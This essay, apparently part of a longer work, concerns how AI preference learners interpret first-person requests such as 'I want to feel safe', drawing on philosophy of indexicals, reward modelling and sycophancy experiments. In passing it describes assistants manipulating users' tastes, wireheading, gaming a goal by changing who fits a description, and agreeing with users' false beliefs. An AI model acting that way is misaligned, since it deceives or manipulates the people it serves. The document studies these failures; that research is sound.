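The choices were also hypothetical, but real choices show a similar pattern. *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 561 American medical students who had just submitted their rankings of hospital training posts. The rankings differed systematically from what the students expected would make them happiest.

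### Paying for places you will never visit

If people value a state for its own sake, they should be willing to pay for it even if they will never experience it. *Existence Value*, a textbook chapter on cost-benefit analysis, uses "existence value" to mean the value people place on things they will never consume, such as a remote wilderness. Because people don't buy wildernesses, economists often estimate this value by asking people what they would pay to protect one, a method called contingent valuation.

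The most famous example followed the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska in March 1989. In *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) asked a national sample of American households what they would pay to prevent another such spill. The total came to about $3 billion, according to Carson (2012), while a different team put the direct economic losses at $4 million. On these figures, nearly all of the value Americans placed on the coast was unrelated to using it.

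Critics doubt that such answers measure the value of the coast at all. Respondents don't have to pay, and their answers can vary surprisingly little with what the money would buy. In a well-known study from the early 1990s by Desvousges and colleagues, separate groups said what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively. Kahneman and Knetsch suggested in 1992 that people who answer such questions are buying moral satisfaction. If so, the stated amount measures a pleasant feeling about helping, which belongs under b rather than a.

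Defenders reply that in well-designed surveys, people are usually willing to pay more for larger benefits. Carson presents the method as a practical alternative to extreme assumptions about goods with no market price. The critics have a good case against taking the dollar amounts literally. But the moral satisfaction itself needs explaining, and people are unlikely to feel good about saving birds unless they think it matters whether the birds live. Like Nozick's deceived parent, they take pleasure in something because they believe it is real.

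### What people want and what is good for them

Many philosophers in this debate ask what makes a life go well for the person living it, which is not always what that person wants. *Happiness, Psychology, and Degrees of Realism* (Lavazza, 2016) divides theories of well-being into three main kinds: hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories.

Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. Hedonism is the best-known mental-state theory, meaning a theory on which only experiences matter in themselves. Hedonists accept that events in the world affect well-being, but only through experiences. A Nobel Prize, for example, can improve the winner's life through the pleasure it brings. Hedonists can also accept that most people refuse the experience machine and still hold that it would be good for them.

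Desire theories hold that people's lives go better when they get what they want. Most people want to live in contact with reality, so on this view the machine would be bad for them but good for the minority who want to plug in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the latter result as a difficulty for the theory, because most people think that a life in the machine is not a good one. Objective-list theorists avoid this result by holding that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. Nozick similarly thought that contact with reality is important whether or not people desire it, and that they desire it because it is important.

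In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin argued that people have two kinds of interests. Experiential interests are in things people do because they enjoy them, such as eating well or watching a favourite film again. If the film bores them, they lose nothing by turning it off. Critical interests are in things people believe make their lives better as a whole, such as being close to their children. A father who is not close to his children has missed something even if he never feels the lack, and he can be wrong about what his critical interests are. Dworkin's distinction suggests that neither the experience reading nor the state reading is right for every request. "I want to feel cosy" usually expresses an experiential interest, whereas "I want to feel close to my daughter" probably expresses a critical one.

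Derek Parfit raised the opposite worry in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that satisfying some desires does a person no good. He imagined a case in which he meets a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease, strongly wants the stranger to recover, and then forgets the meeting. Much later the stranger is cured, but Parfit never hears of it. A desire theory without restrictions implies that the cure makes Parfit's life go better, which he found implausible. One response is to count only desires about a person's own life.

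Parfit's case of the stranger is a problem for a theory of well-being, but a preference learner does not need to settle whether the cure benefited Parfit. If he had asked an assistant to help the stranger, the cure would have been what he asked for. An assistant that ignored the request because he would never learn the outcome would be refusing to help him with something he wanted.

A preference learner's estimates are therefore closer to what people want than to what is good for them. The comparison formula finds the returns that best predict people's choices, including choices that reflect mistakes or attachment to the status quo. This also makes the surveys easier to apply, because a preference learner needs only the claim that most people value reality, while philosophers need a further argument to conclude that reality is good for people. But the learner has to learn what particular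 people want, and 42 percent of Weijers's online respondents would have accepted the more enjoyable machine.

Satisfaction ratings instead measure how an experience felt. If a user gives the evening with the muted alarm five stars, a hedonist could treat that as a fair measure of how good the evening was for the user, as long as no burglar tried the door. The rating would accurately measure what the user wanted only if the user, knowing about the bolt, would still have chosen to have the alarm muted.

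## Replacing "I" with a person in the world

After a learner has worked out what kind of thing its user wants, it still has to work out who the user wants it for. When the user with the broken bolt says "I want to feel safe", "I" refers to her. If her assistant adopted the sentence word for word, "I" would refer to the assistant. Words such as "I", "here" and "now" are called indexicals, and what they refer to depends on who says them, where and when. To turn the sentence into a goal about the world, the assistant has to replace "I" with something that refers to the user.

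Her name is the obvious candidate. But two philosophers argued in 1979 that names and descriptions can't do everything that "I" does.

### The shopper with the torn sack

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack and tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap. Eventually Perry realised that he was the shopper, and he stopped and straightened the sack in his own cart.

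John Perry had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. This belief was true and it was about him, but he looked in his own cart only when he came to believe something he would have expressed as "I am making a mess". Replacing "I" with his name doesn't explain the change, because "John Perry is making a mess" would have stopped him only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which contains "I" again. If he had thought he was Charles de Gaulle, "De Gaulle is making a mess" would have worked just as well.

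Seeing the right man isn't enough either. Suppose Perry had seen himself in a mirror at the end of the aisle without recognising himself. He could have pointed and said "He is making a mess", expressing a true belief about the right person, and still pushed his cart faster to catch up.

Perry concludes that what someone believes differs from the state they are in when they believe it. Shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are all in the same state and will all check their own carts, though each believes something about a different person. Other people can share the belief about Perry without being in that state. A shop worker who noticed the sugar would tap him on the shoulder instead of searching for a sack of her own. An assistant should be in the shop worker's position, thinking about the right person without being in that person's state.

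Perry (2022) explains in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* that he meant only that an indexical can convey information that other expressions for the same thing don't. Many critics had taken him to mean that the mind contains a special inner word for "I". In his example, Jane's office-mate learns why she is running out of the door if she says that a meeting starts *now*, but if she says it starts at noon, he learns only that she will leave at some point that day. Some philosophers still think indexicals aren't special, since people can also know someone under one name and fail to recognise them under another. An assistant has to identify its user correctly whichever side is right.

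### Two gods

In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Since they already know every fact about the world, they must lack knowledge of some other kind.

Wants can go beyond the facts about the world in the same way. Suppose both gods like their world exactly as it is, and neither cares which god he is. If one of them started wanting to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a new want, but he still wouldn't want the world to be any different.

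Lewis calls such beliefs and wants *de se*, Latin for "about oneself". A de se want is about oneself as oneself, like the wish to be healthy. A *de re* want is about a particular person or thing, which the person who has the want may not recognise under another description. A *de dicto* want is for a description of the world to be true, whoever makes it true.

One night Ana, the user with the broken bolt, sees a picture on her phone of a woman asleep in a house with its door ajar. She wants the woman to be safe, but doesn't realise the picture is an old one of her. This want is de re, and it is about Ana, but she wouldn't express it with "I". If she wants whoever lives at 12 Mill Lane to be safe, her want is de dicto. Only "I want to be safe" expresses a de se want.

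### Centred worlds

A possible world is a complete way things could be. W. V. Quine, whose proposal Lewis discusses, considered a cat that is running from a dog and wants to get onto a roof. The set of possible worlds in which the cat is on the roof doesn't fully describe this want, because some worlds contain two cats just like this one, one on a roof and one in a dog's jaws. The cat would like to be the first and would hate to be the second, so it neither wants nor fears such a world as a whole.

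Quine solved this by marking a point in each world, in the middle of one of the cats. In the version used here, a centred world is a possible world together with a marked individual and a marked time. The cat wants the centred worlds in which the marked cat is on a roof. The time matters because people can also be unsure when they are, like Lewis's insomniac, who knows exactly which night he spends lying awake but not what time it is.

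Let u(w, i, t) be the value that a speaker puts on being individual i at time t in world w. Lewis points out that decision theory hardly changes if people's beliefs and wants are about centred worlds, because people still weigh values by probabilities and choose accordingly.

Ana's assistant can't use u directly, though. It has to choose between outcomes for the world, such as one in which it calls a locksmith and one in which it doesn't, and it needs a single value for each. The conversion is

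U(w) = u(w, d(w), t).

Here d is a rule that picks out the speaker in each world, and t is the time the request is about. Suppose Ana wants to be behind a locked door tonight, so u is 1 if i's door locks at t and 0 if it doesn't. In one possible world, Ana's door locks and her neighbour Ben's doesn't. Then u is 1 for Ana and 0 for Ben, so the assistant can't score the world until d picks out one of them. If d picks out Ana, U(w) is 1. This example uses the state reading, on which Ana wants the door itself to lock. On the experience reading, u would be 1 if i felt safe, and the conversion would work the same way.

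A helper can sometimes make this conversion when the speaker can't. Lewis discusses Perry's case of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library. Lingens has worked out that he is one of two lost amnesiacs, one at Stanford who can get out by going downstairs and one in the Widener Library who has to go up. In a world where both men go down, only one escapes, so Lingens can't say how good that world is for him until he knows which man he is. But if he phoned a helper who could trace the call to Stanford, the helper could let d pick out the man at Stanford and tell him to go down.

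The assistant has to identify the time as well as the person. In another of Perry's examples, a professor believes all along that his meeting starts at noon, but he leaves his office only when he comes to believe that it starts *now*. If a home assistant stored the request "Make it comfortable for tonight" and read it again a week later, it would prepare the house on the wrong night unless it had replaced "tonight" with a date.

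### A robot that wants coffee

The simplest mistake is to let d pick out the assistant. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes how this could happen with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do. A robot watches people in the morning and correctly infers that they want coffee. If it then adopts their reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. In the same way, Ana's assistant might lock the room that holds its own computers.

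Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this flaw easy to fix. The robot should always aim to maximize reward *for the human*, and should learn over time what that reward is. They model this as a game between a human, H, and a robot, R, who receive the same reward. The reward depends on a number θ that only the human knows at the start.

In one of their examples, the players make office supplies, and θ measures how much the human prefers paperclips to staples. A batch of p paperclips and q staples is worth θp + (1 − θ)q. The robot watches the human make two items, then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If it concludes that θ is 0.8, the paperclips are worth 72, the staples 18 and the mixed batch 50, so it makes paperclips.

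The designers defined the state of the world as the number of paperclips and staples that *the human*, H, owns, so the robot doesn't keep the paperclips for itself. They replaced "I" with H before the robot learned anything. This solves the problem when designers know in advance who the human is, but an assistant that takes requests from the public has to work out who H is each time.

### A description that someone else comes to fit

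Designers often identify people by descriptions, such as "the account holder". Perry explains why a description can't replace "I". Suppose that in the supermarket he had thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi, having forgotten that he had shaved and gone to the A & P instead. The description would not have fitted him and might have fitted a stranger, but "I" would still have referred to him.

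The danger is greater when a system pursues a goal, because its actions can change who fits the description. Ana's assistant could meet its goal by repairing her bolt or by transferring the account to Ben, whose door already locks.

| What the assistant does | Value if d picks out Ana | Value if d picks out the account holder |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Repairs Ana's bolt | 1 | 1 |
| Moves the account to Ben | 0 | 1 |

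Changing the name on an account costs less than hiring a locksmith, so an assistant whose goal refers to "the account holder" would have a reason to drop Ana as a customer. Designers can avoid this by making d return the same person in every world. The account details may help the assistant identify Ana when she makes the request, but they shouldn't remain part of the goal.

Sometimes the speaker means whoever fits the description. A landlord who says "I want the tenant to feel safe" probably means whoever is renting the flat at the time. Even "I" can work like this. A nurse who tells a hospital's alarm system "I need to hear that" usually wants whoever is on duty to hear it, and doesn't want the system to call her at home.

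### Several candidates, or none

A rule that returns the same person in every world assumes that each world contains exactly one such person. Thought experiments about copying challenge this assumption. Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* asks how an agent could come to care about itself in particular, and one such thought experiment appears in the discussion below the essay. An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist hopes that the copy will choose the two units, but the copy is also an egoist and takes the one unit for itself.

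Suppose the egoist had told an assistant beforehand, "I want as much pleasure as possible". If d picks out the copy that makes the choice, the options are worth 1 and 0. If the assistant instead adds up both copies' pleasure, the options are worth 1 and 2. The request gives no reason to prefer either rule, because "I" could refer to only one person when the egoist made it.

Wei Dai describes three ways to design a selfish agent:

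- Its goal depends on its own perceptions.
- Its goal contains a fixed, detailed description of the agent.
- It starts out caring about everyone, and stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observations as it has.

With the first or third design, two copies can come to want different things once their experiences differ. A fixed description would presumably still fit both copies, but people aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. If human self-interest resembles the first or third design, what Ana wants for herself now doesn't determine what an assistant should do if there are later two copies of her.

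Derek Parfit thought that such cases should change how people view their own futures. Moore and Gottlieb, in *Never forget where you came from*, summarise two of his arguments. In the Branch Line case, a machine copies someone who goes on living. The copy is a different person, but Parfit argued that the original has just as much reason to care about the copy's future as about their own. In the Combined Spectrum, scientists replace more and more of a person's body and mind until the result is someone else. Parfit argued that at some point it becomes an empty question whether the person who wakes up is the original. He concluded that personal identity isn't what matters when people care about their futures.

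If Parfit is right, there may be no fact for d to track in these cases. Nobody can copy a person yet, but developers routinely run many copies of an AI agent, and these agents can send requests to other AI systems. People do already go through deep changes. Suppose Ana told her assistant years ago that she always wanted to live in her own house, and dementia has since left her unable to recognise the house or her own name. Her family may disagree about whether the assistant should still act on that request, and about whether the woman who made it still exists to benefit from it.

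### Later selves with other tastes

Smaller changes also cause trouble, because requests about feelings are often about the future. Ana, who is forty and likes rooms at 18 degrees, might say, "I want to feel comfortable here when I'm old." If she will like 22 degrees at seventy, an assistant that used her present taste would leave her cold. In this case, the assistant should clearly use her later taste.

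In other cases it makes more sense to judge by the person's present taste. A novelist who says "I want to feel proud of my work in ten years" hopes to meet the standards she has now, or higher ones. If her standards fell until anything pleased her, she would feel proud without having got what she wanted.

Using the later person's tastes also gives an assistant an incentive to change those tastes. For example, an assistant whose goal was to make Ana comfortable at seventy could spend thirty years getting her used to the cold. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay about directing AI systems towards human values, distinguishes an easy version of this problem, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal (wireheading), from a hard version, in which it manipulates people so that their values become easier to satisfy.

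Using only people's present tastes would remove that incentive, but those tastes would then override any they develop later. This conflict can't arise in the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define, because they assume that θ never changes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues name preference change as one of the challenges in aligning AI with human preferences.

### Translating between points of view

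One argument in AI alignment research is that the problem with "I" is a sign of a missing theory. Suppose Alice wants plenty of good food in her stomach. Bob has no natural desire to fill Alice's stomach, so to help her he has to relativize her goal, or translate it into a goal from his own point of view. He must give the food to Alice. If he copied her goal unchanged, he would eat it himself. This is easy enough with food, but it gets harder the more a goal depends on the details of someone's mind. If Alice wants a beautiful room, Bob has to work out what she would find beautiful rather than rely on his own taste.

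Physicists have a theory for the same kind of problem with positions and speeds. For example, a passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h on a train moving at 100 km/h is moving at about 105 km/h relative to the ground. According to the argument, a system that serves other agents needs a comparable theory for meanings, covering everything from the food in a person's stomach to their taste in art. Nobody has worked out such a theory in detail.

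The conversion formula is only a small part of a general theory. Once someone has specified u, d and t, the formula converts Ana's want into a value for each world, much as adding the train's speed converts a passenger's speed relative to the train into speed relative to the ground. The hard cases arise because people disagree about how to specify u, d and t. So the argument is right that a general theory is missing, but most requests don't need one. For example, Bob can cook dinner for Alice without deciding what he would do if there were two copies of her.

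Some theory does exist, though. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* develops a formal decision theory in which agents reason about which computations the physical universe is running. This lets an agent locate itself in the universe.

A proposal that uses related tools defines the user by their causal relationship to the AI system. The system would first look for its precursors, meaning agents that could have prevented it from existing. These include the person who pressed the start button, but also that person's cat, which could have gnawed through the power cable, and distant aliens, who could have invaded Earth. The system would then have to narrow the list, for example to agents with a very close causal effect on it. The proposal tries to define d without using "I", but two exact copies of a user might both pass the test, and the engineer who starts the system may not be the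 person who needs its help.

### Three versions of human values

Another argument, from an online forum, concerns values that people share rather than one user's requests. Its conclusion is bleaker. A system that learns from human behaviour will notice that humans care a great deal about human suffering, and it could interpret this in three ways:

- **De re:** humans care about one particular species, which is *Homo sapiens*.
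- **De dicto:** humans care about anything with some quality, such as intelligence, and humans have it.
- **De se:** humans care about their own kind.

According to the argument, all three versions of these values cause problems if the system adopts them. The de re version is implausible, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans had picked one species on Earth and it happened to be their own. The de dicto version is unstable, because AI systems might come to have more of the quality than humans do. The de se version is the most likely, since evolution would favour it, but a system that adopted it would care about AI systems.

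The argument conflates why people have their values with what a system should value to help them. The best explanation of people's values may well be de se, but a system can accept that explanation and still have the de re goal of helping these particular people. A lawyer knows her client cares about his money because it is his, and she protects it even though it isn't hers. Coincidence is a reason to doubt a de re explanation of people's values. That objection doesn't apply to a system's de re goal, because its designers choose the people deliberately.

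The de se danger also depends on how the learner describes what it observes. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner's world model normally includes the human. If the learner watches person 24 reach for a cookie, it will infer that person 24 should get a cookie. Making it infer "I should get a cookie" would take extra work. The robot in the coffee example wants its own cup only if it has learned to value coffee for whoever is acting.

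How well the de dicto version works depends on the description. "The most intelligent beings" is a terrible choice. "Those who gave the feedback" is better, although AI systems now supply some of the feedback developers use.

The claim that all three versions fail is therefore too strong, since a de re goal can work. But the reply to critics is right that people often want an AI system to act as a human would. Suppose Ana says "I don't want to lie to my neighbours". An assistant that always let d pick out Ana would help her to be honest, but might itself lie to the neighbours on her behalf. When Ana wants coffee, the assistant should bring it to her, but here it should copy her want and apply it to its own conduct.

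The author also worries that a system with de re goals would be inflexible, because it would value humans without having people's reasons for doing so. It might struggle with questions its designers never considered, such as whether a copied mind counts as human.

### Pointing at the speaker

People ordinarily understand "I" without any theory. When a customer says "I'll have the soup", the waiter knows that "I" means the customer, and he only has to keep track of who ordered. He doesn't need to know the customer's name or what would make a copy of someone the same person. Language models also resolve pronouns routinely, so an assistant may seem to need only a stable pointer to the speaker.

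Lewis's account of de re belief supports this reply. People can have beliefs about someone without knowing what makes that person who they are. They need only what he calls a relation of acquaintance, in which their state depends on the other person's in a way suited to carrying reliable information. A driver has this relation to the driver of the car ahead, as a reader does to an author. Causal influence alone isn't enough, since someone made late for years by traffic jams that a stranger caused doesn't thereby have beliefs about the stranger. An assistant is acquainted with its user through the messages it receives.

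Unlike a description of what the user wants, a pointer also lets a system have the goal of cooperating with people before it knows much about their goals. *The Pointers Problem* uses the term "compressed pointer" for a small amount of information that directs a system to human values without spelling them out. A commenter on Wei Dai's essay distinguishes a pointer from a best guess by asking what happens when the guess is wrong. Suppose the assistant thinks Ana likes the house at 18 degrees, and she tells it that she prefers 21. An assistant whose goal was to match its original guess will keep the house at 18, while one whose goal was to give Ana what she likes will turn up the heating.

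But a system can understand who "I" refers to without having a goal about that person. The shop worker may know whose sack is leaking and not care. Likewise, a language model could identify Ana correctly in every conversation but have learned some other goal from its training, such as writing replies that evaluators like. Those evaluators may also disagree about whose feelings they are judging. Even a goal that does concern Ana could go wrong if the system's concept of safety differed from hers.

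The pointer "the person talking to me" raises a further problem because it contains an indexical, "me". Suppose one copy of an assistant serves Ana and another serves Ben. Both copies know everything about the two houses, including that one copy serves each, but neither knows whom to help unless it also knows which copy it is. Lewis describes the same problem with two gods who know every fact about their world except which god each of them is.

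This isn't necessarily a flaw. Perry calls indexicals "efficient" because different people can say different things with the same words. He sees the same efficiency in nature, where one design serves millions of animals that each have to act on their own surroundings. Similarly, a company that trains one model for millions of users can't practically train a separate goal for each of them, but "help the person talking to me" can give each running copy the right goal.

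The drawback is that the goal changes with the speaker. If a burglar picks up Ana's phone and says "I want the door open", "I" now refers to the burglar. Similarly, if the assistant forwards "I want to feel safe" to another system without saying who said it, that system may take "I" to mean the assistant. The discussion of Wei Dai's essay compares a pointer to oneself with a memory address, which leads to different data if someone copies only the address to another machine.

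David Kaplan's distinction between character and content, which Perry uses to explain indexicals, suggests a partial solution. The *character* of "I" is the rule that it refers to whoever is speaking, and its *content* on a particular occasion is that speaker. The assistant can apply the rule once, when Ana makes her request, and then store the content: Ana, her front door and tonight's date. After that, a new account holder or a new voice on the phone can't change whom the request was about. Storing Ana doesn't settle what to do if there are two of her, or if her tastes change. The assistant also has to verify that the speaker is Ana, as a careful locksmith would by asking for identification.

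## How trained models treat first-person statements

An assistant can connect "I want to feel safe" to Ana only if there is a record of who said it. Developers who train a reward model usually combine many people's choices without telling the model who made which choice. If Ana says a quiet evening felt pleasant and Ben says it felt eerie, the training data contain two conflicting judgements of the same evening, although each person was describing their own feelings.

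A language model can also mishandle "I" later, when it processes a request. It may identify the speaker correctly and still confuse what that person thinks or feels with the actual state of the world.

### One score for many speakers

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the effect of leaving out the speaker. It uses "hidden context" for anything that influences people's feedback but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the evaluator's identity or the day of the week. The paper proves that with hidden context, the usual comparison formula ranks options by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another option in a comparison. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs.

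Suppose an assistant plans meals for a canteen and learns from evaluators who always choose the dish they enjoy more.

| | Plain dish | Hot dish |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment of 60% of evaluators | 2 | 1 |
| Enjoyment of the other 40% | 0 | 10 |
| Mean enjoyment | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Comparisons won | 60% | 40% |

The reward model gives the plain dish the higher score, although mean enjoyment of the hot dish is almost four times as high. With β = 1, the plain dish's 60 percent win rate corresponds to a difference in return of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The model would learn the same difference from one person who slightly preferred the plain dish and often chose the hot one by mistake, but nobody in the canteen fits that description.

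More comparisons wouldn't help. If the 40 percent enjoyed the hot dish at 1 instead of 10, they would still choose it every time, but its mean would fall to 1.0, below the plain dish's 1.2. The data would be identical in both cases, so no method can tell from comparisons alone which dish people enjoy more on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this problem affects every method that learns only from such comparisons. They also showed that the learned ranking matches the ranking by mean if people's departures from the mean are independent and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every option. The canteen doesn't meet this condition, because the departures range from −1.2 to 0.8 for the plain dish and from −3.6 to 5.4 for the hot one.

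The mean isn't always a better target. It requires comparing one person's 10 with another person's 2, and it gives the most influence to whoever has the strongest feelings, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. But their example supports using the mean. A company asks users of its college-admissions chatbot whether they prefer to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most are well off and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Poorer students then miss advice they need to afford college, just to save the majority a small inconvenience.

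Under Borda count, the result also depends on which other options the developers include. Suppose they add an extra-hot dish. The 60 percent rank the dishes plain, hot, extra hot, and the 40 percent rank them hot, extra hot, plain. The plain dish wins 60 percent of its comparisons with each of the others. The hot dish wins 40 percent of its comparisons with the plain dish and all of its comparisons with the extra-hot one, for an average of 70 percent. The reward model now ranks the hot dish first, although nobody has changed their mind about plain and hot. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failing of Borda count, which can fail to pick an option that beats every other option head to head.

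The evaluators who like plain food could get their dish back by lying. If they all claimed to prefer extra hot to hot, the hot dish's average would fall to 40 percent and the extra-hot dish's would rise to 50 percent, leaving the plain dish first at 60 percent. So people can have a reason to misreport how much they would enjoy things, even when the developers only want to know what they like.

Pooling also hides disagreements about what people want from an experience. A single reward model trained on the choices of Weijers's online respondents would score reality higher for everyone, including the 42 percent who would have accepted the more enjoyable machine. Pooling can also hide disagreement when some contractors judge replies by their own feelings and others by the writer's. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that evaluators who interpret their instructions differently may be judging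 by different objectives without anyone recording the difference.

Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of possible scores. They tested it on comparisons of chatbot replies in which some evaluators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When they trained one version of the method on each kind of judgement separately, the replies accounted for 89 and 77 percent of the variation in scores. When they mixed the two kinds, this fell to 53 percent, which showed that something was missing from the data. The canteen could likewise learn from a wide range of scores that people disagree about a dish, but not which diner should get it.

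### A reward model for each person

To serve each user, developers have to include in the data who gave each piece of feedback. An individual reward model estimates one person's preferences from that person's earlier choices. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal reply and another who prefers a casual one. A shared model averages their choices, scores the replies about equally and satisfies neither user.

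Few people give enough feedback to train a model from scratch, so most methods also use feedback from other users. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compares several of them. PAL, PReF and LoRe learn a few components that all users share, then fit a short list of numbers for each person. In the canteen, one component might score the dishes 2 and 1, and another 0 and 10. A new diner's first few choices would show how much weight to give each component. VPL uses a neural network to summarise a person's comparisons in a similar list of numbers. GPO takes the comparisons as part of its input, and SynthesizeMe turns them into a written description of the person, which a language model uses to judge new replies.

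*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these methods on 2,830 pairs of replies to questions about art, lifestyle and society. One reply in each pair met the asker's particular requirements and the other avoided them, so random guessing would pick the right reply half the time. Human annotators rated both kinds of reply highly for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but on the personal requirements they gave the better replies almost 5 out of 5 and the others about 1.5.

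| Reward model | What it uses to represent the person | Accuracy across the three subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison model | Nothing | 58–61% |
| PAL | Numbers that weight shared components | 49–51% |
| VPL | Numbers inferred from comparisons | 58–67% |
| GPO | The person's examples | 59–68% |
| SynthesizeMe | A written description | 58–62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Nothing | 72–76% |

The best result came from Gemini 3 Flash, a general language model that received no information about the person. Ma and colleagues suggest that some personal requirements overlap with what most people want. Gemini 3 Flash had also written the replies, which may have given it an advantage. The test also put the personalised methods at a disadvantage, because they were designed for several questions per person and had to be adapted to data with only one. The results show that knowing who is speaking doesn't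 help much when a system has little other information, but not how well these methods would work for someone who has used an assistant for a year.

Feedback from real people is scarce. PRISM, a collection of conversations in which participants rated language models' replies, has 1,287 users with about six conversations each after the filtering described in *One Adapts to Any* (2026). On a personalised version of PRISM, a fine-tuned reward model that *P-GenRM* (2026) used as a baseline predicted choices hardly better when built on a language model with 70 billion parameters (63.4 percent correct) than on one with 8 billion (63.3 percent).

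Many tests use invented users. According to *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), two common benchmarks construct users who care about different qualities of a reply, and a third simulates users by combining existing reward models. Researchers can use them to test whether a method recovers a pattern of choices, but not whether it learns what a person wants to feel, because invented users have no experiences.

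An individual reward model can record Ana's choice without identifying what the choice was about. A model trained only on her ratings of how each evening seemed can predict those ratings perfectly and still favour muting the alarm. P-GenRM is also meant to infer each person's criteria, but its examples, such as depth, nuance and sensitivity, are qualities of a reply rather than states of the world.

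### Whether "I" makes models agree

Language models can also misinterpret what one person says. Most experiments on first-person wording study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated view even when it is wrong. Training on people's ratings can encourage sycophancy.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave multiple-choice exam questions to seven language models, each with roughly seven or eight billion parameters. When the prompt included a wrong answer introduced by "I believe the right answer is", the models chose that answer 63.7 percent of the time on average. The rate was about the same whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert.

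Wang and colleagues then attributed the belief to someone else. For example, instead of a professor saying "I believe", the user said of a professor that "they believe". Sycophancy was 13.6 percent higher on average in the first person, and higher in all seven models. In one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, the first-person wording also caused a larger change in the final layers.

To test whether such internal changes affect sycophancy, Wang and colleagues replaced the activity in a late layer with the activity from the same question without an opinion. In Llama, sycophancy dropped by 36 percent. This is good evidence that late-layer activity helps cause sycophancy. But the experiment compared prompts with and without an opinion, so it doesn't establish that the larger change explains the difference between "I" and "they".

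The comparison also changes both the pronoun and whose belief is reported, since "they believe" describes someone other than the user. A test of the word "I" alone would compare "I believe" with "Ana believes" in a conversation where the model knew that Ana was the user. None of the experiments described here did this.

Another problem is that agreeing with someone can be reasonable. If a friend expects a negotiation to fail, that is some evidence that it will. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) allowed for this by asking models for a probability in three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, with a named person who believes in an outcome, and with "I believe" in place of the name. The questions were about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. The difference between the probabilities in the last two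 conditions shows how much more weight a model gives to the user's belief than to the named person's.

Atwell and colleagues measured shifts in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that an outcome happens to the probability that it doesn't. The last column of the table shows how much the extra shift for "I" would change an estimate of 50 percent.

| Model | Shift when a named person believes it | Extra shift when "I" believe it | An estimate of 50% would become |
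|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 52% |

The user's belief had an extra effect in all six models, but the effect was small in the two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o-mini responded mostly to the fact that somebody held the belief. In Llama 3.2 1B, the extra shift fell from 1.16 to 0.35 when Atwell and colleagues sampled five answers to each question. The large effects in small models may not carry over to the strongest models of 2026.

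Other wordings can increase sycophancy more than "I" does. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites controlled experiments by Shaikh and colleagues in which first-person framing amplified sycophancy. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) compared 21 ways of stating an opinion, using 14 models and about 42,000 factual questions. When the opinion was wrong, attributing it to an unnamed expert lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points, more than any wording with "I think". The largest drop, 29 points, came from "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?"

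Seo and colleagues interpret the effect of "we" as a sign that models follow opinions presented as shared. But some of the apparent sycophancy may be a correct answer to a question about what the speakers think. Someone who has just heard that "we" think X could answer X without believing it. A version that ended by asking what *you* think avoided this problem, and the biggest drop came from the version without that ending.

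### Answering about the world instead of the speaker

Models also make the opposite mistake, in which the facts change their answer about what a user believes. KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions by Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues, tests whether language models can distinguish belief, knowledge and fact. In some questions, a user states a belief and then asks whether they hold it. The correct answer is yes, even if the belief is false. Zou gives a similar example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), in which he tells a chatbot that he believes humans use only 10 percent of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. The chatbot explains that the 10 percent figure is a myth without answering his question.

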